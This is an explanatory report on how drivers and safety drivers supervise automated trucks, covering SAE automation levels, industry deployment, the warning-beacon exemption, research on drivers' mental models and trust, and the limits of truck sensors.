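# What drivers of self-driving trucks must understand to intervene safely

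## Who supervises an automated truck

An automated truck is a goods vehicle in which computers do some or all of the driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) feed data to software that steers, brakes and accelerates. A few of these trucks run with nobody in the cab, but many more carry a person who has to notice and correct the software's mistakes. That job varies so much from truck to truck that calling someone a "driver" no longer makes clear what they do.

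Engineers divide the driving task into two parts. One is steering and controlling speed, and the other is watching the surroundings and responding to them. SAE International, an engineering society, sorts automation into levels from 0 to 5 in its standard J3016. Three of those levels matter here, and they differ in who must notice a problem and who must act on it.

At Level 2, known as assisted driving, the system steers and holds the speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times, notice problems and act on them. The driver remains responsible. At Level 3, the system drives within stated conditions and must notice problems itself. The driver may look away but must take over when asked. At Level 4, the system must both notice and handle problems within its conditions, coming to a safe stop if necessary, and it needs no driver. The term "automated driving system" covers Level 3 and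 above. It excludes Level 2 because the driver still has to watch the road.

### One motorway, three levels

A loaded truck might be travelling along a motorway at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second. Two kilometres ahead, roadworks close its lane, and yellow temporary lines cut across the old white ones. The truck's makers designed its system for ordinary marked lanes and ruled out roadworks. A system's operating limits, which the standards call its operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which its makers designed it. This truck will reach those limits in 80 seconds.

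A Level 2 system may give no warning during those 80 seconds. It may follow the white lines and steer straight at the barrier, or it may switch off with a chime at the last moment. The definition of Level 2 does not require the system to detect roadworks. The driver has no backup and has to see the sign, remember that the system cannot cope with roadworks, and steer.

The driver of a Level 3 truck may be doing paperwork, so the system has to detect that it is approaching its limits and issue a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. The amount of warning depends on what triggers the request. If the truck's digital map already includes roadworks on the route, the request can come more than a minute before the truck reaches them. If the cameras first detect the cones at 200 metres, the driver has eight seconds to put down the paperwork, look at the road, understand the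 situation and steer.

Suppose the truck also has a failing brake. The driver then pulls onto the hard shoulder and stops. This puts the truck in a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a system or driver brings it to when the trip cannot safely continue. At Level 3 the driver is responsible for reaching this state, though a manufacturer may add an automatic stop in case the driver does not respond.

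A Level 4 system cannot rely on a human to take over. If it cannot pass roadworks, it must leave the motorway before reaching them or stop by itself. In a 2018 Transport Topics article, *Defining Driver Responsibility When Trucks Begin to Drive Themselves*, Kartik Tiwari of the start-up Starsky Robotics said he expected his firm's trucks eventually to pull off the road or, as a last resort, come gradually to a stop. Stopping on a motorway can leave the truck stationary in a lane of moving traffic, so a "minimal risk condition" can still be dangerous.

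Tiwari also thought it futile and ultimately unsafe to build trucks that might hand control back unexpectedly. Others in the same article gave their own reasons for skipping Level 3. Richard Beyer of Bendix, a brake supplier, wanted the system to put the truck in a safe condition before returning control to the driver. Jason Roycht of Bosch said the industry saw its business benefit at Levels 4 and 5. The analyst Richard Bishop partly disagreed, saying that the risk is lower in slow traffic jams and that a driver freed from watching the road could do other work. He pointed to the Audi A8, a passenger car for which Audi had announced Level 3 driving below 37.3 mph (60 km/h).

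Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, reports that the industry would still like to avoid settling on Level 3, even though he considers it less of a technical and safety problem for the companies. His view can be reconciled with Tiwari's. Level 3 is easier to build because a human covers whatever the system cannot handle, and Tiwari objected to relying on that human at short notice.

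### The people in the cab

The driver of an assisted truck must detect everything unaided, including a car cutting in, debris, a faded lane line, and whether the system is still steering. Roycht objected that Level 2 in trucks gives drivers a false sense of security while leaving them with most of the responsibility.

A Level 3 driver does not have to watch for hazards while the system is driving, but must remain able to notice a takeover request and respond to it, so the driver cannot sleep in the bunk. The driver must also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even without a takeover request.

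The safety driver, a trained person at the wheel of a Level 4 truck under test, has the hardest supervisory job, which now has its own training standards. The truck's makers intend it to need no help, but they are still finding its errors. The errors that matter most are those the system fails to detect, because it will not request a takeover when they occur. Starsky's test trucks did signal the driver to take over, much as a Level 3 truck would, but a safety driver cannot count on such a signal. Beyer said in 2018 that Level 4 and Level 5 prototypes "are really Level 2". He was talking about sensors that go blank in bad weather, and the hardware has improved since. His remark still describes the safety driver's duty, however, because the specified level is the makers' goal and the driver has to supervise the truck in its current state.

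In some test crews, a second person reads the system's display, which shows what the software has detected and where it plans to go, and calls out anything that does not match the road. The driver can then keep looking through the windscreen. The second person helps only if there is time to act on what they notice. In 2022, a TuSimple test truck swerved into a highway barrier with a safety driver aboard.

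Finally, an observer rides in a Level 4 truck but has no duty to drive, so the truck's safety doesn't depend on the observer noticing anything. Whatever their job title, a person is an observer only if the company doesn't rely on them to take the wheel. Kodiak, a US developer of self-driving trucks, has "safety observers" in its cabs, but they can take control, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026), so they are safety drivers in this report's terms.

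### Where each role exists in late 2026

Most automated trucking, by distance, is done with a driver supervising the system, and China is the main example. According to IDTechEx's *Assisted Driving Systems Are Powering a Million km a Day in China* (2025), Chinese trucks with assisted driving systems cover more than a million kilometres a day. IDTechEx, a market research firm, relied on a visit to the developer Inceptio and interviews with its staff, so the figures are best read as Inceptio's claims. They include 300 million kilometres of accumulated automated driving, use of the system over more than 90% of highway distance, and up to 94% fewer accidents than with manual driving. Inceptio markets the product as "L2+", but the driver must still watch the road, as with any Level 2 system.

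The savings come from using fewer drivers. IDTechEx reports that on the 800-kilometre run between Nanchang and Shanghai, one assisted truck with one driver now does work that used to take two trucks and four drivers. On a route of about 1,300 kilometres from Guangzhou to Luohe, a relay hub in Wuhan helped to cut the number of drivers from six to four. Inceptio argues that the system reduces fatigue and so extends the hours a person can safely drive. That may be right, but at an average of 80 km/h, the 800-kilometre run requires one driver to watch for ten hours, without a colleague to take over halfway. The accident figure does not settle the matter either, because "up to" gives the best result rather than the usual one, and IDTechEx does not say how comparable the manual trips were.

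For now, Level 3 drivers are found mainly in passenger cars. *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) surveys the systems on sale and the evidence on how people use them, and treats driver misuse as something a manufacturer can reasonably foresee.

Companies use safety drivers while testing their trucks, or while hauling freight before they feel ready to run with no one in the cab. Kodiak, for example, hauled more than 1,300 loads for the furniture retailer IKEA over four years, all with a safety observer aboard, according to Land Line's *Expect to see more driverless trucks in 2027*. In September 2026 the company said its trucks were completing the Dallas–Houston run on Interstate 45 without the observer taking control, and that it would remove the observer by the end of the year. Kodiak AI (2026) rated its own safety case, the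 structured argument that a truck is safe enough to run, 93% ready. *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks* (Hays, 2026) reports that Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, gave the same year-end target for a first vehicle.

In December 2026, the Canadian developer Waabi announced cement deliveries from Dallas to a data-centre site in West Texas, over motorways and city streets. According to the Russian-language iXBT report *Автономные грузовики Waabi уже выполняют перевозки цемента из Далласа на стройку дата-центра* (2026), Waabi does not plan driverless operation until 2027 and has not disclosed whether a safety driver rides along. Its operating chief, Lior Ron, says the trucks can make two trips in one working cycle without stopping for a driver's compulsory rest. US rules cap driving at 11 hours after 10 hours off duty, and anyone supervising from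 the cab would still need rest.

Testing is newer in California. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that in August, Kodiak and its larger rival Aurora received the state's first permits to test autonomous trucks, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

Aurora already hauls freight in Texas in trucks with no driver. According to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?*, the company claimed in October to have passed 500,000 driverless miles since its commercial launch. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Aurora planned to go from 30 trucks to 200 by the end of 2026.

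Other counts of the fleet are larger but measure different things. Aurora reported a fleet of 109 trucks of the heaviest class in its spring application to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US trucking regulator, according to FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026). Aurora did not say that all 109 ran with no one in the cab, though some press reports interpreted it that way. Its mileage suggests that many of the trucks had people in them. Aurora told the regulator that 34 of its trucks covered more than 500,000 miles in the three months to 9 January 2026. If its driverless total since launch had only just passed that number nine months later, someone must have been aboard for much of the earlier distance.

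On 28 October Aurora repeated its target of 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. It also said production would reach 20 trucks a week in early December (Land Line, *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*). That pace would add roughly 80 trucks by New Year, so whether Aurora meets the target depends on how many trucks were on the road before December's increase and which trucks it counts. Charger Logistics, a customer, has agreed to take up to 500 trucks in 2027 and 2028 under what the German investor page *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026) describes as a non-binding letter of intent. Aurora's figure for 2030 is 30,000 trucks.

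### Beacons instead of triangles

A truck driver still has duties after the truck stops. Under US federal rules, a driver who stops on a highway or its shoulder must switch on the hazard flashers and set out warning devices within ten minutes. These are usually three reflective triangles: one about 10 feet from the truck on the traffic side, one about 100 feet behind it and one about 100 feet ahead. If an automated truck reaches a minimal risk condition with nobody aboard, no one is there to set them out.

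Aurora and the robotaxi company Waymo asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead of warning triangles, and FMCSA (2024) refused. Aurora sued, then dropped the case after the agency granted a temporary waiver. The first waiver, set out in FMCSA's *Letter to Aurora Operations, Inc. Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025), ran for three months from 10 October 2025. An exemption followed, in force from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. It lets any carrier operating Level 4 trucks use cab-mounted beacons instead of the triangles. In Aurora's application, these were amber lights high on each side of the cab. Aurora had pointed out that the exemption would apply even with a human driver present.

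The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small-business truckers, opposed the exemption throughout. *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light*, an article in OOIDA's own magazine, Land Line, lists its objections. OOIDA argued that a beacon is no use if its lights fail or the truck is lying on its side. It also argued that the research Aurora submitted did not cover the range of curves, hills, weather, trailer types and failures that the rule exists for, and that a human driver matters most when complex systems break down. FMCSA answered that triangles also fall over, and that drivers misplace them or are too badly hurt to place them. It said it had no data to suggest that beacons fail more often.

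That answer is fair, but an absence of data supports neither side. Under the first waiver, Aurora knew of no faults, and its trucks had no collisions while stopped with beacons flashing. However, the beacons were on for nearly ten hours across all 34 trucks, which can show that the lights work but is far too short to measure how often another vehicle hits a stopped truck. Waymo sponsored one of the two studies Aurora submitted, and Aurora wrote the other. Still, beacons remove a real danger created by the triangle rule, which requires a person to walk along a live motorway.

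A freight hauler, Kostas Giannoulias, has challenged the earlier waivers in the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit. On 5 October, the court declined to suspend them. He asked it to reconsider the same day, citing internal documents that he says came from a current Aurora employee.

### What replaces the supervising driver

Lights can replace warning triangles, but it is harder to replace a safety driver who watches for errors the system has not detected. A driverless system has to monitor itself, with backup brakes, steering and computers to bring the truck to a stop. Fong notes that Level 4 trucks also request remote assistance when they need it. But a truck can request assistance only after it detects a problem, so it will not do so if it misinterprets the road without detecting the error.

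Companies respond to this objection by testing with safety drivers until they judge such errors rare enough, then explaining their reasoning in a safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would require developers to write safety cases. In Land Line's *OOIDA on driverless truck exemption*, the association's president, Todd Spencer, objects that the bill would not require the federal government to verify the safety cases, and that companies could put trucks on the road before showing the cases to anyone in government.

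## What counts as understanding the system

To catch an error that the system has missed, a driver needs some idea of what the truck is about to do. That idea comes from the driver's mental model, which is the driver's beliefs about what the system is for, how it works and what it will do next. Manser, Campbell and colleagues define it similarly in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust and Mental Model*, but call it the user's "knowledge". "Belief" is the safer word because drivers act on their model just as readily when it is wrong.

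The driver of the truck heading for roadworks might believe that the system is meant for ordinary motorways, that it steers by the painted lines, and that it will therefore follow the old white lines towards the barrier. Of these beliefs, the last prompts the driver to take the wheel in time.

### Knowing a limit and expecting it

A lot of engineering knowledge doesn't help a driver predict what the truck will do. A driver may be able to explain how laser pulses measure distance and still wrongly assume that the truck will brake for a car stopped in its lane. Another driver may know only that two sets of lane lines confuse the system, which is enough to be ready at roadworks. Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Exploring Factors Related to Drivers' Mental Model of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, quote a broader definition that includes what the system contains and why it works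 as it does. Knowing why helps when a driver can apply it to a new situation. Someone who knows that the truck steers by painted lines can guess, without being told, that snow will cause trouble.

A driver can also know the right fact and fail to use it. For example, a driver may correctly say at the depot that the system cannot handle roadworks. If the truck then gets through a short coned-off stretch without trouble, the same driver may expect it to cope with the next one. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) describes a distinction by Seppelt and Victor that fits this case. People build a general mental model from manuals and marketing, and an applied one from using the system. A written test mostly measures the general model, but the applied model matters more when the truck reaches roadworks.

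Trust is a willingness to depend on the system, and a driver can have it with hardly any beliefs about what the system does. One of the car drivers Novakazi interviewed trusted an unfamiliar system because the brand had a strong reputation. Another, in Sweden, saw no use for the system because the driver would be legally liable if the car ran someone over, an objection that better information about how well it steered would not have resolved.

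Awareness of the present traffic is different again. Suppose a driver sees a van standing in the lane 150 metres ahead and leaves the brake alone, expecting the truck to stop. The driver is fully aware of the traffic and wrong about the truck. A colleague may know perfectly well that the system misses stationary vehicles, but be reading a message when the van comes into view. (Mode awareness, which is knowing which functions are active now and who is responsible for what, also has to be kept up to date during the trip.)

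A simulator study with car drivers, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, gives some evidence that automation can delay drivers' response to a hazard without delaying when they see it. With the system steering and their hands off the wheel, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later than in manual driving, and with less time left before a collision. There was little sign that automation changed when they first looked at the hazard. The only significant difference in first looks involved a pedestrian who never became a hazard, and the researchers suspected it was a chance result. Perhaps the drivers saw the danger and waited for the car to deal with it. They may also have needed longer because their hands were off the wheel.

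### Told about the obstacle, and still surprised

The most striking evidence on expectations comes from a series of experiments in Sweden on passenger cars with assisted driving, which Victor and colleagues published in 2018. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues re-examined two of those experiments, in which 76 people drove on a test track near Gothenburg.

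Each person sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes while it followed another car at a constant distance, at no more than 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the software, which researchers call a Wizard-of-Oz study. The participants were told to supervise the car continuously, as they would in normal driving, and to intervene whenever necessary. Sixteen of them got these instructions in writing, and 60 had more detailed classroom training. The instructors gave examples of situations the car could not handle, including potholes and objects in the lane. If a participant looked away for too long or too often, a test leader in the back triggered a reminder on the instrument display.

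After half an hour an object stood in the lane, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The participants could first see it from about 206 metres away, 11 seconds before they would reach it. About three seconds later the car in front hid it again. Then that car swerved out of the lane, leaving the object about 60 metres ahead and three seconds away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. (A truck at 90 km/h would cover 75 metres in those three seconds.)

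Fifty-five drivers avoided the object and 21 (28%) hit it, according to *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, slides by the Volvo Cars researcher Ljung Aust (2020). Pipkorn and colleagues put the share who hit it at one-third. Some of the 21 never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring other participants to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference to the crash rate, and neither did the choice of object.

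Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers crashed because they expected the car to act. After the drive, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected this, even though they had been instructed otherwise. At least five of the 21 who crashed must have had the classroom training, because only 16 participants were given just a sheet of instructions.

The evidence on whether these drivers were watching the road before they crashed is mixed. Tivesten and colleagues studied their glances during the half-hour before the obstacle appeared and linked three patterns to a higher risk of crashing. The most common, found in 70% of those who crashed, was paying little attention to the road ahead. Another was responding slowly to the reminders. The third was an unusually fixed gaze on the centre of the road, which is hard to call inattention. So looking away probably contributed to many of the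 crashes, but some drivers who had been staring ahead crashed because their expectations were wrong.

The drivers' own accounts also need some caution, because they were given after the event, when someone who has just hit an obstacle has good reason to say that the car should have stopped. The comparison with the drivers who avoided the obstacle is also unclear. Pipkorn and colleagues write that 74% of those drivers "did expect or were uncertain about" an intervention by the car, but the sentence reads as if a "not" were missing. If the printed wording is right, expecting help was common in both groups, and the drivers who avoided the obstacle were those who realised in time that no help was coming. The other answers fit that reading. 85% of the drivers who avoided the obstacle said they had realised that they needed to act, some of them late, while 77% of those who crashed said they had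 realised too late or not at all.

### What car owners believe

Wrong beliefs about assisted driving are common even among people whose cars have it. Huang and colleagues surveyed Chinese owners of cars with recent assisted driving systems, about half of them Teslas. They recruited people online, mainly through owners' groups on social media. Of the 781 people who answered, the researchers kept 287, removing those who lacked a suitable car, failed attention or speed checks, or gave contradictory answers. The 287 had an average age of 30, and only 25 were women.

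The questionnaire contained 49 statements about what the system could and could not do, many of them with a photo or video. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 6. The statements covered adaptive cruise control (which keeps a set speed and a distance from the vehicle ahead), lane centring, newer functions such as automatic lane changes, and limits such as difficulty in construction zones.

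The researchers scored each person from 0 to 100 by how close their answers were to perfect ones, then grouped similar drivers together. The largest group, 124 people, had middling knowledge of everything. Eighty people, or 28%, had weak knowledge throughout. Another 56 understood cruise control and the system's limits but were weak on lane centring. Only 27 people, or 9%, understood both cruise control and lane centring well, and even they were weaker on the newer functions, where nobody in the survey scored 70 or more.

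A score like this cannot separate knowledge from a habit of saying yes, since a driver who believes the car can do everything will be right about every function it really has. In a second analysis, Huang and colleagues therefore used signal detection theory, a method for telling how well someone separates real signals from noise. They treated the 34 true statements as signals and the 15 false ones as noise. If H is the share of true statements a driver accepts and F the share of false ones, the usual formulas are:

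d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The first measure, d′, shows how well the driver tells true statements from false ones, and a value of 0 means no better than guessing. The second, c, shows the driver's leaning, and a negative value means a tendency to agree. (The paper prints both formulas with the signs the other way round, but its discussion of the results follows the usual convention.)

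The last two columns below convert the averages back into percentages to show how a driver with exactly average scores would answer.

| Topic | Average d′ | Average c | True statements accepted | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.4 | −1.1 | 90% | 82% |
| Lane centring | 0.3 | −0.9 | 85% | 77% |
| Newer functions | 0.2 | −1.1 | 88% | 84% |
| Limits | 0.4 | −0.8 | 84% | 73% |

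On the newer functions, this driver believes almost as many false statements as true ones. The figures are rough, because the 15 false statements cover four topics, with fewer than four per topic on average, and because cautious answers such as "slightly agree" pull d′ towards zero. Even so, the driver's tendency to say yes is large, and it is dangerous because a supervisor with this tendency credits the car with abilities it lacks.

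People who had owned their car for less than a year did better on lane centring than longer-term owners, and length of ownership made no clear difference to knowledge of the limits. Huang and colleagues suggest that failures are so rare in daily driving that owners seldom get a chance to correct a wrong belief. This could be even more true for someone who supervises a truck all day, since a rare fault may not occur for months. But the survey questioned each driver only once, so it cannot show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

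The researchers did not separate professional drivers from other respondents. They noted that some respondents who drove long distances might be truck drivers whose training had given them a better understanding, but they could not check this.

### When can I use it, and what do I have to do?

Novakazi compared four studies of car drivers to examine how drivers themselves make sense of a system, whereas a questionnaire tests them on topics researchers have chosen. One study was an online survey with about 2,100 responses from Germany, Spain, China and the United States. Another recorded 132 cars in Sweden for seven months, followed by interviews with 12 drivers. In the other two, 20 people in the San Francisco area and 16 in Gothenburg rode in Wizard-of-Oz cars that offered two levels of automation, and talked about what they thought was happening.

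Whatever the level of automation, drivers explained the system by answering much the same questions: when can I use it, what does the vehicle do, and what should I do? The answers depend on one another, so a mistake about what the truck can do leads to a mistake about the driver's own job. For example, a driver who wrongly believes that the truck can handle roadworks will also believe that there is no need to watch closely there.

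Survey respondents often used their systems on roads or in conditions outside the intended limits. One driver in Sweden would switch the system on for extra safety when "not fully alert" early in the morning. This driver misunderstood the system, because assisted driving depends on an alert driver to catch its mistakes. Another thought the system could be used almost anywhere, as long as the driver trusted the car.

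People can be mistaken about which system their vehicle has. One participant in Gothenburg was keen to try the more automated system in the city because they had read that it worked well there. But the researchers had built that system as a prototype for the study, so the participant must have read about a different one. News reports and friends had already shaped what the participant expected. Truck drivers could easily make the same mistake if they read about driverless trucks in Texas and then drove an assisted truck that can do far less.

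Drivers also misunderstood the system in ways that made them too cautious. Many participants in the Gothenburg study thought they were responsible for watching the road at both Level 2 and Level 3, so they could not see why the car offered both. They were right about Level 2, but Level 3 does not require drivers to watch the road. Doing so anyway is harmless on a short drive, but the driver loses the main benefit of Level 3.

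Novakazi's comparison shows well what drivers' understanding consists of, but not whether people who gave better answers intervened sooner. A sample of 16 or 20 first-time users also cannot establish how common any one belief is.

### Trusting it here, but not there

Drivers' beliefs about the system affect how much they rely on it. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how dependable the system is in the current situation, so the right amount changes during a trip. One of the Swedish car drivers said that more trust was justified on a clear road with light traffic than when having to pass another vehicle.

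Over-reliance means depending on the system more than it deserves. The 21 test-track drivers who hit the obstacle are an example, since all of them reported high trust in the car's ability to handle it, and no driver with low trust crashed. But the researchers asked for those ratings only after the event, so they don't measure trust beforehand. Novakazi also recounts the fatal crash of a Tesla Model S, a passenger car, in May 2016. The car was on Autopilot and did not slow or give a forward-collision warning, and its driver did not try to intervene. US investigators attributed the crash to "inattention due to overreliance".

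Disuse is the opposite failure, in which the driver relies on the system too little or switches it off where it works well. One driver in the Swedish interviews had expected more of the system than it could deliver and decided not to use it at all. Disuse wastes some of a private car owner's money, but it can spoil a safety driver's test, because a driver who takes over every time another vehicle comes near never finds out what the software would have done.

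Manser and colleagues argue that a more accurate understanding should make an appropriate level of trust more likely. The Chinese survey seems to contradict them. On all four topics, drivers' ability to tell true statements from false ones was unrelated to their trust in the system. Trust was instead associated with a tendency to judge statements true. For the newer functions, each extra point on a five-point trust scale was associated with a 0.34 drop in c, meaning a greater readiness to believe that the functions existed. Drivers with at least six months' experience also trusted the system more.

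The contradiction is weaker than it looks because the survey measured trust with general statements such as "The ADAS system is reliable" (ADAS means advanced driver assistance systems). A well-informed driver should trust the system more on a clear motorway and less at roadworks, and these differences could cancel out in one overall rating. To measure calibration, researchers would have to ask about particular situations and preferably watch what drivers do in them.

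### Does knowing more make a driver safer?

Few studies link what drivers know to how they supervise. Huang and colleagues cite two simulator studies that do, both with car drivers. Gaspar and colleagues found that people with a better understanding of adaptive cruise control responded faster when it failed to detect an object ahead. Rossi and colleagues gave people different information about the system beforehand, and found that their understanding predicted how steadily they kept their lane position after taking over. Because the researchers controlled what people were told, the result is harder to attribute to careful people both reading manuals and driving well.

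Huang and colleagues report earlier findings that car drivers who did not know the limits of cruise control and lane centring watched the road less and did other things at the wheel more often. One would expect this behaviour from drivers with a wrong mental model, but the inattention could instead have come first and kept them from noticing the limits.

Other studies measure only how drivers answer questions about the system. Manser and colleagues put 48 car drivers in a simulator for four drives each, two with a Level 3 system and two with a Level 4 system. Some drivers had a basic display, and others had one that turned yellow and beeped when conditions were difficult, such as when lane lines had faded. On questionnaires, drivers showed a more accurate understanding of the Level 4 system than of the Level 3 one, regardless of how often they had used it.

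That may have more to do with the systems than with the drivers. The Level 4 car held its lane past the faded lines, so anyone who assumed it would do so could answer correctly. The Level 3 car wavered there, so a driver had to know where it would have trouble. The researchers also staged a failure in which the Level 3 car drove straight on at a curve until the driver took over. This would have been a good test of whether the better-informed drivers reacted sooner, but the researchers left those results for a later publication.

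The Swedish test-track experiment is the strongest evidence that drivers who have been told about a limit can't be counted on to act on it. Everyone there had been told to expect objects in the lane, and more than a quarter of them hit one. Some of the 55 who steered or braked in time might have crashed without the instructions, but the experiment had no uninformed group to compare them with.

These results can be reconciled if knowledge helps mainly when something on the road brings it to mind. A driver who has learned to think "the car in front is hiding something, and mine may not stop for it" has more reason to watch for that car to swerve than one who has learned "objects in the lane" as a category in a lesson. This explanation is plausible, but none of the studies tested it directly.

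No published study appears to have measured truck drivers' mental models of an automated truck, or compared those models with how the same drivers supervise it. Results from car drivers could underestimate or overestimate how well truck drivers would intervene. Truck drivers get professional training and may come to know one vehicle and one route in detail. But they also spend far longer watching the system work properly, which is what the test-track drivers did for the half-hour before the obstacle.

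A useful test of whether a driver understands the system well enough to intervene is whether the knowledge changes what the driver watches, predicts or does. For example, a driver who knows that the truck steers by painted lines passes if they look for old markings when approaching roadworks, expect the truck to drift towards them and already have both hands on the wheel, but not if they can only say how the truck steers.

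## What the sensors can and cannot detect

Knowing that a truck steers by painted lines helps a driver because the driver can see the lines too. Much of what else is worth knowing about sensors is which conditions drivers can see from the cab, such as spray or a low sun, predict that a particular sensor will do badly.

### Three ways to measure the road

A camera records light in enough detail for software to read lane lines and signs and to tell a lorry from a bridge. But a picture contains no distances, so the software has to estimate them, for example from how large a car appears. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), which reviews how all three types of sensor fail, describes cameras as highly sensitive to lighting and weather.

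Lidar sends out laser pulses and, in the most common design, times their return. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a pulse that comes back after one microsecond has hit something 150 metres away. Many such pulses produce a three-dimensional map of points, by day or night. Very dark surfaces absorb much of the light and may leave gaps in the map. Fog, rain and snow scatter the light.

Fog is hard on lidar because the pulse has to cross it twice. *FogDrive* (2026), *FogDrive* (2026) being a synthetic dataset for testing perception software, uses a standard formula for the power that returns from an object at distance R:

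P ∝ exp(−2αR)

Here α is how strongly the fog weakens light over each metre. Visibility, V, is the distance at which an object's contrast drops to 5% of its clear-air value, so exp(−αV) = 0.05. The share of the clear-air signal that survives from an object at distance R is therefore 0.05 raised to the power 2R/V. If visibility is 100 metres, a car 50 metres away returns about 5% of its clear-air signal, and a car 100 metres away returns 0.25%. This assumes that fog weakens the laser about as much as visible light. In dense fog, droplets close to the truck can return more light than the car behind them, so the lidar records a point in the fog instead of the car. These figures come from a simulation, and a real lidar's range in fog also depends on how weak a signal it can detect.

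Radar sends out radio waves. The delay of their echoes gives an object's distance, and the change in their frequency gives how fast it is approaching. Darkness does not affect radar and fog affects it very little, which is why *FogDrive* has no fog effect in its radar data. Heavy rain affects it more, because raindrops weaken the signal and add clutter, though radar generally still copes with rain better than cameras and lidar do, according to research cited in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026). Radar's main weakness is that it is much better at detecting a reflective object than at showing what the object is or exactly where it is. Radio waves can also bounce off a barrier or tunnel wall and produce a "ghost" object where the road is empty.

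### Why stopped vehicles are difficult for radar

A moving car stands out on radar because its speed differs from that of everything fixed to the ground. When a truck travels at 29 m/s (65 mph), a broken-down lorry ahead approaches it at 29 m/s, as do the road sign and bridge beyond, so the lorry does not stand out from them.

The radar must rely on direction to work out which stationary objects are in the truck's path. At 150 metres, an error of one degree shifts an object's apparent position sideways by 2.6 metres, enough to make a lorry on the hard shoulder appear to be in the truck's lane. A vertical error can make an overhead bridge appear to block the road. A truck that braked hard for every fixed piece of metal would soon cause a crash behind it, so designers made some radar-based systems discount stationary objects, or warn about them without braking.

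The operator's manual for Bendix's Wingman Fusion describes one such compromise. This truck system combines a bumper radar with a windscreen camera. It controls speed and brakes but doesn't steer, so it does less than a Level 2 system. When a sizable metal object stands in the lane, the driver gets an alert up to three seconds before impact, but bridges and signs may set off the same alert. The truck brakes automatically only if the system definitely identifies the object as a vehicle, which it fails to do with some trailers. The system does not react to pedestrians, animals, non-metallic objects, or oncoming or crossing traffic. It may also miss motorcycles and logging trailers, which have little metal for the radar to detect.

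Other systems differ, and one brand's system can change a lot between versions. Today's Trucking's *Daimler delivers automation, leaves truck drivers in control* traces the changes in Detroit Assurance, the safety system in Freightliner trucks. The first version only gave warnings. Version 2.0 braked partially for a stationary object, 4.0 braked fully, and 5.0 combined radar with a camera and could brake for a moving pedestrian. According to Detroit's sales sheet, the newest version also covers vehicles in the next lane and vehicles standing at an angle, as they often do after a crash. Work Truck's *Freightliner Expands Detroit Assurance Safety Features for Cascadia* reports that this version becomes standard on Freightliner Cascadias built from December 2026. A driver who switches between trucks in one fleet could therefore have one truck that brakes for a stalled car and another that only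 gives a warning.

### Signs of trouble from the cab

If low sun is making the driver squint, it is probably impairing the camera too. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Collision-Avoidance Assist*, from a passenger-car manual, lists sun glare, heavy rain, snow, thick fog and a dirty windscreen among the conditions that can impair the front camera.

Spray is less obvious, because a truck driver sits high up behind working wipers, while a bumper radar sits low, in the dirty water that the vehicle ahead throws up. The driver may therefore have a better view than the sensor. Toyota warns car drivers about water, snow and dust from a vehicle ahead, and about bugs, dirt and ice on the sensor. Radio waves pass through rain fairly well, but a layer of mud or slush on the radar's cover weakens them on the way out and again on the way back.

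Snow can hide lane lines and clog sensors, so the system misses things. Lidar can also detect snowflakes and raindrops, which may register as false obstacles unless software filters them out, as *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) explains. In a snowstorm, a driver should be ready for the truck to brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it needs to.

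Faded or conflicting lines matter most when steering depends on them. *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving* (Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth, 2020) describes tests of a prototype Level 3 truck on a German track. The truck's camera had to find lane markings for it to steer, while its radar detected objects to brake for. The radar could not detect painted lines, so it could not take over if the camera lost them. A safety notice to drivers of Oregon's state fleet vehicles (State of Oregon, 2024) says lane cameras may miss lines in rain, snow, fog or dust. It also lists construction zones and temporary lanes, where it tells drivers to turn the lane features off. The driver approaching the roadworks in the earlier example would need to do this.

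Debris is harder to predict because it often appears without warning. A strip of tyre lies low, contains little metal and looks much like the road surface. Radar may barely detect it, and a camera system may not have learned to recognise it. The driver of a truck with a basic camera and radar should assume that the truck will not brake for tyres, timber or a garbage bag like the one in the Swedish experiment.

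The trailer blocks the view behind, and in a turn it swings across the area that side sensors on the cab are supposed to cover. Trailers also change from job to job, so sensors fixed to the tractor have to work with trailers of different lengths that may carry no sensors of their own. Detroit's newest system detects vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists on both sides of the truck, including in blind spots, but a driver should not assume it detects a cyclist beside the trailer's rear wheels. Towing can impair a car's sensors too, and another edition of Kia's manual lists a trailer or carrier near the rear corner radar as one possible cause.

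### Combining the readings

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one picture of the road. A camera may identify a lorry without measuring its exact distance, while radar may detect an unidentified metal object 120 metres ahead. If both readings come from the same direction, the software can treat them as one lorry 120 metres ahead.

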